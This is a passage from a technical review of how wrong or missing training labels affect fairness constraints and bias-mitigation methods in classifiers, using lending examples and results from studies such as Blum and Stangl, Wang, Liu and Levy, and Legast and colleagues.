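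The proof does not show that the ideal distribution describes anyone's actual situation. Several distributions can meet the conditions, and Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing one close to the observed data. A lender that uses the cut-off of 2 today will still approve 15.9% of group B's defaulters and lose money on them. The labels in this example were correct, so the measured loss of accuracy is real.

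Better features can reduce the loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group more separable if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features do not. To the example, they add a second test on which group B's positive cases average 2 and its negative cases average 1. With both tests, the best accuracy in group B rises from 93.3% to 94.3%, and the accuracy of the rule that satisfies equal opportunity rises from 90.9% to 92.7%.

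### Datasets with two sets of labels

Simulated label errors may be simpler than real ones, so Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built a dataset of 856 records of high school students, each with a fair label and a biased one. The fair label is whether the student passed an exam. Lenders (2024) describes the dataset in detail in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*.

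To create the biased label, participants read student profiles that included details such as study time and alcohol consumption. They ranked the students by expected performance, eight at a time. Some participants had first seen material suggesting that boys do worse at school. The researchers then labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each set as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing.

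| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Labelled as passing | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Labelled as failing, among those who passed | 15.0% | 30.3% |
| Labelled as passing, among those who failed | 25.4% | 8.5% |

Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels with four interventions that aimed at equal pass rates for boys and girls. Massaging and the reductions method looked effective when judged by the biased labels, but when judged by the exam results, they narrowed the gap and were less accurate than no intervention. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys received a positive prediction but often not the boys who had passed. Situation testing, which compares each student with similar students, gave better results, especially with logistic regression.

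A possible reason is that the errors followed stereotypes. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 94 had passed but were labeled as failing. A model trained on those labels learns to rank such students low, so a method that relabels borderline cases may never correct their labels. Simulations that change labels at random within a group do not reproduce this problem.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used the same student data in a benchmark of ten interventions. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse than the others on the exam results. The two studies agree that biased labels give a misleading ranking of methods, but they disagree about whether closing the gap improves accuracy.

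Their designs differ enough to explain this. Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks and varied the strength of each intervention, while Lenders used default settings and several kinds of classifier. The dataset is also small. Each of Lenders's test sets had about 86 students, so changing the prediction for one student changed accuracy by more than a percentage point.

Few datasets have both original and cleaned labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used one that does, CelebA, in which other researchers had cleaned up inconsistent labels for facial features. Training on the cleaned labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open gave an F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, about 10% higher than training on the original labels.

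### When the loss is real

The argument against the trade-off assumes that a fair distribution exists and that researchers know something about it, often that base rates are equal. In the example with 1,000 people per group, suppose the 100 disputed people in group B did default. The records are then correct, a model that reproduces them is perfectly accurate, and enforcing demographic parity lowers true accuracy by 5 points. The records would be identical if those 100 people had not defaulted, so researchers cannot use the records alone to tell which case is true.

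Wick and colleagues accept that earlier findings of a trade-off are sound under their own assumptions, and write that each user has to decide which assumptions fit the data. Lenders is more sceptical and thinks sex and age are each probably related to at least one characteristic relevant to a decision. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, assume that students' true potential is equally distributed across groups, but note that this may not hold for other definitions of the true label.

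Census data provide an example with more reliable labels. Defrance and colleagues predicted who has public health insurance in the United States, using survey data that they consider free of label bias, though not of other biases. Without an intervention, accuracy was 78.8%. They then required each group's rate of positive predictions to be within 10% of the overall rate, considering each protected attribute separately. The best method reached 77.5% accuracy. The reductions method reached only 49.6%, so most of its loss came from the method rather than the fairness rule.

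Better prediction may not remove the conflict either. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that when a model is trained without a fairness rule, its scores violate demographic parity and equalized odds more strongly as they approach the best possible scores.

Correct labels also do not make up for missing features. In the earlier example where half of group B had no credit flag, every label was right, yet requiring exact equalized odds lowered the highest achievable accuracy from 80% to 70%. A lender in that position needs the missing flags, and re-checking who repaid would not help.

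Part of the dispute is about what the label should mean. An exam result is a fair label for how well a student performed, but Lenders points out that some students could afford private lessons and others could not. Someone who wants to predict performance will treat the effect of those lessons as part of the true label, while someone who wants to predict ability will treat it as an error in the label. The two may therefore disagree about whether a fairness intervention made a model more accurate.

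### Measuring accuracy without correct labels

Most teams have only one set of labels and reason to doubt it. The best remedy is to re-label a random sample and report accuracy on that sample. *False Confidence* (2026) illustrates the danger of using a model's predictions as labels instead. The paper evaluated a model that outlines neck vertebrae in medical images, using 76 images that experts had labelled. When another model's predictions replaced the experts' labels, performance looked about 8 points better. The gap between age groups shrank but became statistically significant, because the machine labels contained less noise. The paper recommends reporting results on the expert-labelled images.

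Comparing two models takes fewer new labels, because only the cases on which they disagree affect which is more accurate. The model that repeats the records and the model that approves 100 more people in group B agree about the other 1,900 people. If the lender re-checks a random 40 of the 100 people on whom they disagree and finds that 30 had repaid, it can be fairly confident that the second model is more accurate. To estimate each group's error rates, it would still need a random sample from the whole group.

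Correct labels also help set the threshold at which a score becomes a positive decision. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this on mammograms, using models trained with biased labels for one subgroup. When the subgroups were hard to tell apart, a threshold set on correct labels kept error rates close to those of a model trained on correct labels. A threshold set on biased labels lowered the true positive rate in every subgroup by nearly 10 percentage points. But when the biased labels belonged to a small subgroup that was easy to identify, its true positive rate fell even with a threshold set on correct labels.

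Some teams can wait for a later outcome. A lender that has trained its model on loan officers' past decisions can check it against repayments instead, but it observes repayment only for people who received a loan. Rateike and colleagues describe a remedy that gives every applicant some chance of approval. If the lender approves a random 5% of the people it would otherwise reject, each of them stands for 20 similar applicants in the calculation. Because so few people carry so much weight, the estimates can vary widely. Rateike and colleagues reduce this variation by also learning from the features of rejected applicants. A later outcome, such as rearrest, may itself be biased.

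If neither option is available, the team can report accuracy under several assumed error rates, similar to the sensitivity analysis by Fogliato and colleagues. The table shows these accuracy figures for the two models the lender is comparing. The figures are based on the assumption that any repayers recorded as defaulters are among the 100 people whom only the second model approves. Both models would reject any other repayers recorded as defaulters, which would lower both figures equally.

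| Share of group B who repaid but are recorded as defaulters | True accuracy, model that repeats the records | True accuracy, model that approves 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 2% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 95% | 100% |

The choice between the models depends on whether the share is above or below 5%. If the lender knows that one branch recorded late payments as defaults, and that the branch handled 8% of group B's loans, it can check how many of those customers eventually paid. Without such information, it should publish the whole range, because the single figure from the records would favour the first model by 5 points whatever the true share is.

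## Training a fair model when labels are wrong

A team may have to train on labels it knows are unreliable. A fairness constraint can then help or harm, depending on which labels are wrong.

An earlier example showed how a fairness constraint can create a gap between groups. Half the people in each of two equal groups would repay, and the lender's model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. After random errors flip a fifth of group B's labels, the model's measured rates for that group are 74% and 26%. Enforcing equalized odds on these labels lowers group A's true accuracy from 90% to 74% and overall accuracy from 90% to 82%, without benefiting group B.

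### How label errors change the measured rates

Of every 100 recorded repayers in group B, 80 really repaid and 20 defaulted. The model approves 90% of the 80, which is 72 people, and 10% of the 20, which is 2. The measured true positive rate is therefore 74%. In general,

measured TPR = (1 − noise) × TPR + noise × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates against the true labels, and noise is the share of recorded positives that are really negative. The measured false positive rate follows in the same way from the share of recorded negatives that are really positive: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Both calculations assume that the errors are random among people with the same group and true label. If they follow a stereotype that the model has learned, the formula no longer holds.

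The noise in the formula equals the share of flipped labels only because half of group B would repay. If only 20% would repay, flipping a fifth of the labels would mean that half of the recorded repayers were actually defaulters, and the measured true positive rate would be 50%. Two groups with the same rate of random errors can therefore show a false gap if their base rates differ.

The direction of the errors matters too. The table shows results for different errors in group B's labels, with the original base rate of 50% and the same model.

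| Errors in group B's labels | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 20% of repayers recorded as defaulters | 90% | 23% |
| 20% of defaulters recorded as repayers | 77% | 10% |
| 20% of all labels flipped | 74% | 26% |

When the only errors are repayers recorded as defaulters, the measured true positive rate stays correct, so the lender does not have to change the model to satisfy equal opportunity. Satisfying equalized odds requires a change under all three kinds of error.

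### When equal opportunity recovers the best model

A constraint can also do more than avoid harm. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true data. In their model, group A's records are correct, and three things can go wrong with group B's:

- a positive record stays in the data only with probability β₊;
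- a negative record stays only with probability β₋;
- a positive record that stays becomes negative with probability ν.

The first two are selection bias and the third is label bias. All three happen at random, whatever the person's features.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions about the true data. The best classifier must approve the same share of both groups, and every person must have the same chance η of an outcome that differs from its prediction. These assumptions make the groups' base rates equal. The developer must also have unlimited data and be able to use group membership.

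If r is group B's share of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when both of these conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The constrained classifier rejects everyone in both groups if the first condition fails, and approves everyone if the second fails. The conditions are easiest to meet when group B is small and outcomes are fairly predictable. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold for any amount of bias, provided some records of each kind remain and some positive labels are still correct. If group B is a third of the population, η must be below one quarter.

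When the only fault is that positives are missing, the condition simplifies to

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊ − η] > 0,

which holds whenever group B is a minority and η is below one third.

Blum and Stangl illustrate the problem with an error rate of one third and data that keep only a third of group B's positives. The counts below apply these rates to 180 people in group B, half of whom the best classifier would approve.

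| Group B | Best classifier approves | Best classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, all records | 60 | 30 |
| Defaulted, all records | 30 | 60 |
| Repaid, records that remain | 20 | 10 |
| Defaulted, records that remain | 30 | 60 |

In the remaining records, defaulters outnumber repayers even among the people the lender should approve. Rejecting everyone in group B makes 30 errors on these records, while the best classifier makes 40, so unconstrained training produces a classifier that rejects them all. On the full population, rejecting everyone is correct for only half of group B, while the best classifier is correct for two thirds.

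Under equal opportunity, a classifier that takes this shortcut and rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. If group A also has 180 people, with complete records, rejecting them all raises the group's errors from 60 to 90 and the total to 120. The best classifier satisfies the constraint, because it approves two thirds of the recorded repayers in each group, and it makes only 100 errors in total. Constrained training therefore chooses it, so group A's correct records have in effect corrected the decisions about group B. With these error rates, constrained training would fail only if group B made up at least three quarters of the population.

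Equalized odds works equally well when positives are missing, because their absence does not change either error rate. It fails under label bias, because when the best classifier approves a repayer who is mislabelled as a defaulter, the approval counts as a false positive.

Demographic parity can rule out the best classifier when positive examples are missing from one group's data. Suppose the best classifier makes no errors and approves half of each group. If half of group B's positives are missing, it approves only a third of the people who remain in group B but still half of group A, which violates the requirement that approval rates be equal.

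Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity has similar problems under label bias, but their assumptions imply that it does not when label bias is the only fault. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, so the best classifier still satisfies it. That classifier also makes the fewest errors on the biased data of any that satisfy demographic parity, under the same condition as for equal opportunity. This fits the simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which penalizing unequal approval rates raised true accuracy under label bias.

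### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real datasets are finite, and their groups often have different base rates. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues built a simulator that adds chosen faults to data and compares the resulting model with the best classifier (*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, 2022). They used it to test the recovery result for equalized odds when the minority's positives are missing. The minority was 20% of the population, η was 40%, and the model was a logistic regression with seven parameters.

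The constrained model made the same decision as the best classifier for an average of 84% of people with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000, and 98% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 records, a model without the constraint matched the best classifier more closely if 20% or fewer of the minority's positives were missing. A lender with a small dataset and mild selection bias may therefore gain nothing from the constraint, even if every other assumption holds.

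Unequal base rates caused a larger failure. When the best classifier approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of the minority, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model had 30,000 training records, and the researchers had removed 40% of the minority's positives. With η at 40%, the best classifier's true positive rate is 86% in the majority and 60% in the minority, so a constraint that requires equal true positive rates excludes it.

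Akpinar and colleagues also tested noise that differed by group, keeping it at 40% in the majority's labels and varying it from 0 to 45% in the minority's. As the two levels moved apart, the model trained with equalized odds agreed less with the best classifier about the minority. If the minority's noise is 10%, for example, the best classifier has a measured true positive rate of 90% in the minority and 60% in the majority. The constraint then lowers the rates of the group with the more reliable labels, as it did for group A in the lender example.

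The test labels had 40% noise throughout this experiment. The results are still informative because the researchers measured agreement with the best classifier's decisions, which does not depend on the test labels.

### Constraints that harm the group with correct labels

The harm is greater when a model applies one rule to both groups. In the lender example, such a model has the same true error rates everywhere. To satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, it needs

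TPR = 0.8 × TPR + 0.2 × FPR,

which is possible only if the two rates are equal. The model then approves repayers and defaulters equally often and is useless. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, state this result for any amount of symmetric noise in one of two otherwise identical groups.

To test this effect, they flipped 30% of the women's training labels in the Adult dataset at random and left the men's unchanged. They then trained one model without a constraint and another with the reductions method, which they set to equalise true positive rates. The results below use correct test labels.

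| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the constraint | 91.6% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy with the constraint | 88.3% | 73.0% |
| False positive rate without the constraint | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| False positive rate with the constraint | 78.1% | 84.3% |

The constraint reduced the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 to 1.8 points, but mainly because the model classified nearly everyone as positive. Accuracy for men fell by more than 7 points, although their labels had been correct. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 11 to 15 points.

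Wang, Liu and Levy also constructed a case in which a model only appears fair. A quarter of group B's labels are wrong, and the constrained model has a measured true positive rate of 50% in both groups. Against the true labels, the rate is 50% in group A and 67% in group B.

These findings are consistent with the recovery proof because Blum and Stangl assume that every recorded positive in group B is real, whereas Wang, Liu and Levy add errors in both directions. Before enforcing equal opportunity, a lender therefore needs to know whether any of group B's recorded repayers actually defaulted. It can find out by re-checking a sample of them.

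### Correcting the training for label errors

A lender that knows the error rates can correct for them. In the example, it can solve the formulas for the true rates:

TPR = [(1 − noise) × measured TPR − noise × measured FPR] / (1 − 2 × noise).

This version applies when the noise is the same among recorded positives and negatives. For group B, it gives (0.8 × 74% − 0.2 × 26%) / 0.6 = 90%, so the false gap disappears.

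The errors also distort the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. The first of two methods by Wang, Liu and Levy replaces this loss with a surrogate that on average equals the loss correct labels would give. If a fifth of group B's labels are wrong, the surrogate loss is 1.33 when the model disagrees with a recorded label and −0.33 when it agrees. If the model approves a defaulter, the recorded label has an 80% chance of being "defaulted", so the average loss is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. If the model rejects a defaulter, the average loss is 0, and both averages match the loss that the correct label would give.

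Their second method, group peer loss, penalises the model for disagreeing with a person's recorded label, then subtracts a penalty for disagreeing with a label taken at random from someone else. A model that ignores the features and always predicts the most common label gains little from this. The method then divides each group's loss by one minus the sum of its two error rates. If a fifth of group B's labels are flipped in each direction, the divisor is 0.6, so group B's cases count more to compensate for their weaker signal. Group peer loss needs only this one number per group, while the surrogate loss needs both error rates.

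Both methods also adjust the fairness constraint. For this step, Wang, Liu and Levy mix the measured rates a second time, when they should solve the formula for the true rates. In the lender example, this gives 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26% = 64.4% for group B, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 74%. Their version would be right if, among people with the same recorded label, the model approved real repayers and real defaulters equally often, but a useful model approves real repayers more often.

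The methods nevertheless reduced the gap in most of their experiments. The researchers added heavy noise to the training labels and left the test labels correct. In the Adult dataset, for example, they flipped 15% of positive labels and 45% of negative labels for women, and 55% of positive labels and 35% of negative labels for men. All models had an equalized odds constraint. Each cell gives the largest gap in either error rate, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. The corrected methods used estimated noise rates.

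| Dataset | Correct labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Surrogate loss | Group peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5 (84%) | 8.4 (76%) | 1.4 (76%) | 1.7 (75%) |
| COMPAS, any arrest, two groups | 2.3 (65%) | 3.0 (61%) | 0.4 (62%) | 1.1 (65%) |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 5.9 (66%) | 12.9 (54%) | 2.5 (59%) | 1.4 (58%) |
| COMPAS, violent crime, four groups | 0.4 (60%) | 7.2 (52%) | 7.8 (55%) | 0.7 (53%) |
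| German credit | 0.7 (75%) | 2.7 (71%) | 11.1 (72%) | 1.6 (71%) |
| Law students | 0.6 (91%) | 2.7 (90%) | 2.0 (90%) | 0.6 (90%) |

Group peer loss narrowed the gap on all six tasks, and the surrogate loss narrowed it on four. On the German credit data, which have only 1,000 records, the surrogate loss quadrupled the gap. Neither method consistently restored the accuracy lost to the noise, and in several cases accuracy varied by 3 points or more between runs.

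*ProbLog4Fairness* describes a way to correct for label errors without a fairness constraint. The developer writes a short probabilistic program that states how the errors arise, for example that a fifth of the people in group B who repaid are recorded as defaulters. A classifier predicts the true label, and the program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. If the classifier gives an applicant in group B a 90% chance of repaying, the program calculates a 72% chance that the applicant is recorded as having repaid. Training compares the 72% with the recorded label and adjusts the classifier to reduce the difference. After training, the developer uses the classifier without the program.

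This approach can preserve a real difference between groups. In simulations where the true labels differed by group, the classifier came close to the true gap, while methods that enforced demographic parity removed it. On the student data, which had both exam results and biased labels, it predicted the exam results better than massaging and a post-processing method. The test labels were unbiased in both experiments. When the researchers scored the same student models on the biased labels, the other two methods appeared better.

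The program can also describe several sources of error at once. In the CelebA photographs, mistakes in labeling whether a mouth was slightly open were related to smiling, image blur and high cheekbones. A program that included all three did much better on the cleaned labels than programs with only one, but it recovered only part of the improvement from training on cleaned labels.

### Tests on more datasets and kinds of error

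Most of these experiments flipped labels at random within a group, but real errors often follow other patterns. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) compared 22 models on 15 datasets about health, finance, education and other subjects. Its benchmark has six types of label noise, in which errors are purely random or depend on the label, one feature, two features together, either of two features, or time.

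Random label noise did little damage to the strongest models, even at a rate of 40%. Biased noise was much more harmful. To test this, the researchers gave one subgroup in each dataset a 30% noise rate, with most errors in one direction. For example, some poor people with hypertension were labeled healthy. This changed only about 7% of all labels on average but consistently widened the gaps between groups.

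Accuracy often did not reveal when a model had become less fair. On US census data about unemployment, accuracy stayed at about 97% under biased noise, while the gap in true positive rates for logistic regression grew from about 16 percentage points to as much as 79.

Three versions of the reductions method gave mixed results under biased noise. The best version lost less than 1% of its accuracy and at most 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on clean data was already 24% below that of CatBoost, a standard model built from decision trees. The second version's gap in true positive rates was 169% larger than on clean data, and the third version did even worse. Demographic parity constraints were generally more stable than equalized odds constraints. On the unemployment data, constraints helped only when they applied to the attribute related to the errors. A constraint on another attribute left the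 racial gap in place.

In 11 of the 15 datasets, the biased noise mainly turned negative labels into positive ones. The recovery proof does not cover this kind of noise, so the poor results for fairness constraints are not evidence against it, but they show how narrow its scope is. Jackson and colleagues describe adding noise to the training data but do not explicitly say that the test labels were clean, so the size of the measured gaps is less certain than in the Adult experiment. The 2026 study of image segmentation avoided this problem by scoring its models on both corrupted and clean labels.

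A similar uncertainty affects *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose main text does not specify whether the test labels were clean. The researchers added label bias to three collections of face photographs and trained models to predict gender. One of the methods they compared was FairBatch, which changes how often training draws examples from different groups. The gaps below are differences in equal opportunity between racial groups.

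| Dataset and amount of label bias | Ordinary training: accuracy, gap | FairBatch: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 20% | 84.8%, 8.8 points | 80.3%, 12.3 points |
| UTKFace, 40% | 77.0%, 29.1 points | 72.1%, 29.4 points |
| FairFace, 20% | 71.6%, 19.8 points | 68.5%, 16.8 points |
| FairFace, 40% | 65.6%, 40.2 points | 62.9%, 35.7 points |

On UTKFace, FairBatch lost almost 5 points of accuracy without narrowing the gap. On FairFace, it narrowed the gap but lost about 3 points of accuracy. These figures are averages of only three runs, and the 12.3-point gap varied by about 7 points between runs.

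Zhang and colleagues propose learning a weight for each training example, using a small set of examples with fair labels. On the third dataset, which compared people with and without heavy make-up, one version of the method raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.9% under 40% label bias and cut the gap from 19.2 points to 5.2. But on UTKFace, the same version raised accuracy only slightly and did not narrow the gap.

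### Estimating the error rates

Every correction needs the error rates, which cannot be estimated from the recorded labels alone. *ProbLog4Fairness* therefore takes them from background knowledge or from a small subset with both recorded and true labels, rather than learning them along with the classifier.

Wang, Liu and Levy estimated the label error rates without correct labels. They trained a preliminary model and counted the recorded labels that conflicted with its confident predictions. This worked about as well as using the true rates, but they tested it on errors they had added at random. Like other automated checks, the method may miss systematic errors.

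The estimate can also be too high when few labels are wrong. When the researchers applied their methods to Adult without adding noise, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the surrogate loss and to 81.2% with group peer loss. The gap grew from 0.5 points to between 3.5 and 3.8 points. On the COMPAS arrest data, the gap narrowed and accuracy fell by up to 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that the COMPAS labels may contain more human bias.

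Rough estimates of the bias rate can still be useful. In simulations for *ProbLog4Fairness* with a true bias rate of 30%, the classifier was most accurate when the program used the correct rate, but small errors in the rate made little difference. On the student data, a simpler version of the program that ignored errors in favour of students predicted exam results better than the full one. Only 149 students had failed the exam, which may have been too few to estimate how often the biased labels listed a failing student as passing.

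A fairness constraint can be more sensitive to the estimated share of flipped labels. In the table, the lender from the earlier example uses an assumed share to correct group B's measured rates and then enforces exact equalized odds. The true share is 20%.

| Assumed share of flipped labels | Estimated accuracy in B before the constraint | True accuracy in A after it | True accuracy in B after it |
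|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 15% | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% | 90% | 83% |

An estimate that is too low still harms group A, though less than no correction would. An estimate that is too high makes the model look better for group B than for group A, and the constraint then reduces accuracy in group B. At 30%, the estimated accuracy would be 110%, which is impossible, so the lender would know that its assumption was wrong. Re-checking about 250 randomly chosen labels from group B would bring the estimated share within about 5 points of the true share and limit the loss to about 7 points in one group.

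## Matching the mitigation method to the kind of bias

Teams that cannot estimate their label error rates often turn to a standard fairness intervention. Most of these interventions suit one kind of fault in the data and can increase unfairness when the fault is of another kind.

### Why label bias and selection bias need different corrections

Favier and colleagues worked out mathematically which interventions suit which kind of bias. They assume that the data are a distorted record of a fair world, and ask whether a team can still find the model that would be accurate in that world. The answer depends on whether "fair" means that all groups have the same base rate, or that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, even if one group has better features on average.

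For someone with a true chance p of repaying a loan, the two biases distort the data as follows:

label bias: recorded chance = (1 − f) × p + u × (1 − p)

selection bias: recorded odds = (k₊ / k₋) × p / (1 − p).

Here f is the share of the group's repayers recorded as defaulters, and u is the share of its defaulters recorded as repayers. The shares of its repayers and defaulters who remain in the data are k₊ and k₋.

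Suppose groups A and B have 200 people each, and half of each group has a "yes" credit flag. The repayment rate is 90% for people with a "yes" and 10% for people with a "no". Group A's records are complete and correct. The table shows what happens to group B if half of its repayers are missing from the data, or if half of them are recorded as defaulters.

| Chance of repaying, group B | Flag "yes" | Flag "no" |
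|---|---|---|
| True chance | 90% | 10% |
| Half of repayers absent | 82% | 5% |
| Half of repayers absent, after reweighing | 87% | 8% |
| Half of repayers listed as defaulters | 45% | 5% |
| Half of repayers listed as defaulters, after reweighing | 60% | 9% |

Reweighing multiplies the repayment odds of everyone in a group by the same number, as selection bias does. It therefore fully reverses selection bias if the groups' true base rates are equal and the overall share of repayers in the data is correct. Here that share is 43% instead of 50%, so reweighing slightly undercorrects. Reweighing cannot reverse label bias, because no single multiplier of the odds turns both 45% into 90% and 5% into 10%.

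Demographic parity, by contrast, does not depend on the labels, so it is still the right target under label bias if the true base rates are equal. In the example, it leads the lender to approve everyone in group B with a "yes", which is correct even though their recorded chance is only 45%.

When records are missing, the right model no longer satisfies parity in the data. In this example, it approves 50% of group A and 55 of the 150 people left in group B, or 37%. A lender that enforces parity without changing its decisions about group A has to approve 20 people in group B whose label is "no". It would then approve about 61% of group B in the full population. Favier and colleagues conclude that methods which equalise a model's approval rates, during or after training, can overcorrect under selection bias.

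If fairness means that people with the same features get the same chances, dropping the group attribute is a reasonable option under either kind of bias, because the model then has to treat such people alike. It may not work when other features reveal the group.

The data can sometimes rule out a combination of bias and fair world. In one of the paper's invented datasets, all the men with doctorates have positive labels and none of the men with only a bachelor's degree do. If label errors depend only on sex and the true label, the men's labels must all be correct, and their base rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so at most a third of the women's positive labels can have been wrongly changed to negative. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 41%, so the true base rates cannot be equal under this kind of label bias. But the data fit the other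 kind of fair world, because at every level of education the women's rate is two thirds of the men's.

Such a check needs precise probabilities, and it fails if the errors also depend on education. Even when the data fit, many different error rates could have produced them, so a lender cannot use the check to determine how large a correction to make.

Favier and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data with equal base rates, and the results only partly matched the theory. Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts the group from the first model's predictions and training penalises the first model when the second is accurate, did best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as expected. But reweighing did worse than expected under selection bias. The researchers suggest this may be because random forests, the models they used, respond weakly to weights.

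### Tests on student records with known bias

Legast and colleagues tested eight interventions on real records to which they had added one bias at a time. They needed data with little initial disparity so they could treat the original records as the truth. One dataset covers 649 students on a Portuguese course, with boys as the disadvantaged group. They also made a version with 532 students and exactly equal pass rates for boys and girls. Two more datasets come from the Open University, with 7,040 students on a science and technology course and 7,632 on a social science course. Men are the disadvantaged group in both, with a pass rate less than 3 percentage points below women's. Men make up 82% of the science and technology students and 12% of the social science students.

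The researchers added four kinds of bias at increasing intensities:

- label bias, which takes points off the disadvantaged group's scores, with some random noise, before applying the pass mark;
- random selection, which removes members of that group at random;
- self-selection, which removes mainly its members with low scores;
- malicious selection, which removes passing students from the disadvantaged group and failing students from the advantaged one.

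They then trained models on the biased records and tested them on both the biased and the original versions of other students' records. The main results come from random forests.

Without intervention, label bias severely damaged accuracy and fairness. Random selection had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset. In the large datasets, self-selection and malicious selection did little harm except at extreme intensities. But when the researchers removed the most informative features, models trained under these two biases relied more on gender and became much less fair.

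The lender's table suggests why. Losing half of group B's repayers from the data lowers the estimated chance that an applicant flagged "yes" will repay from 90% to 82%, and the lender still approves. If the flag were right only 60% of the time, the estimate would drop from 60% to 43%, and the lender would wrongly reject these applicants. Reweighing would raise it to 53%, enough for the lender to approve them.

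In the large datasets with weak features, models trained without the disadvantaged group were at least as good overall as those trained on the original records. This was because the two groups were so similar that the advantaged group's records were enough to learn from.

The next table gives the researchers' overall ratings, which were measured on the original records and exclude the most extreme bias. "Restored" means results came close to those of a model trained on unbiased data. The researchers left out random selection because its effect was negligible.

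| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Restored | Restored |
| Massaging | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Dropping the group attribute | Helped | Restored | Restored |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | Neutral or harmful | Neutral or harmful | Neutral or harmful |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Neutral or harmful | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
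| Reject option, demographic parity | Restored | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | Neutral or harmful |

Calibrated equalized odds is designed to keep predicted probabilities accurate within each group. It gives some randomly chosen people their group's average probability instead of their own. The average-odds version of reject option classification is designed to reduce the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

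Massaging and reject option classification can only raise the disadvantaged group's outcomes and lower the advantaged group's. Under self-selection, this is the wrong direction because the weaker members of the disadvantaged group are missing, so the group already looks better than it is. Under malicious selection, the direction is right, but methods that aim at demographic parity overcorrect and leave the advantaged group worse off, as the theory predicts.

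Equalized-odds post-processing calculates error rates using the recorded labels, so it preserves some of their bias. In the few cases where it narrowed a gap, it usually lowered accuracy.

The good ratings call for some caution because selection bias did little damage to the large datasets, so a method could score well there mainly by doing no harm. Dropping the group attribute also had an advantage, since the groups barely differed in the label. Reweighing worked with random forests too in these tests, so the type of model is a less convincing explanation for reweighing's poor results in the earlier experiment.

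The design also favoured methods that change borderline decisions. If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a two-point penalty makes boys with an 11 fail, but not boys with a 15. Massaging and reject option classification change such borderline cases. In the student dataset that Lenders studied, errors followed stereotypes, and massaging often changed the wrong people's labels.

Other evidence on massaging is also mixed. *FairSelect* (2026), which describes a toolkit of twelve interventions, lists label bias as the main problem that a local version of massaging addresses. But *Fair-OBNC* (2024), which proposes another way to correct training labels, reports that on a dataset with very few positive cases, massaging's fairness score dropped to zero at every noise level. The proposed method improved fairness but slightly reduced performance.

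### Why biased test labels favour the wrong methods

On the science course, massaging, dropping the group attribute and equalized-odds post-processing looked good when the researchers scored them on labels with the added bias, but all three had lost a great deal of accuracy on the original labels. The two best methods on the original labels were reject option classification aimed at demographic parity and the same method aimed at equal opportunity, both of which had looked poor on the biased labels.

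This is probably because men made up 82% of that course, so most students belonged to the group with wrong labels. Suppose group B makes up 80% of a lender's applicants and half of each group would repay, but the records list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Suppose also that the model ranks applicants who would repay above those who would default, and ranks those recorded as repayers highest.

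| Model | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the records | 50% | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Trained after massaging | 30% | 30% | 92% | 80% |
| Reject option, demographic parity | 37.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Perfect | 50% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

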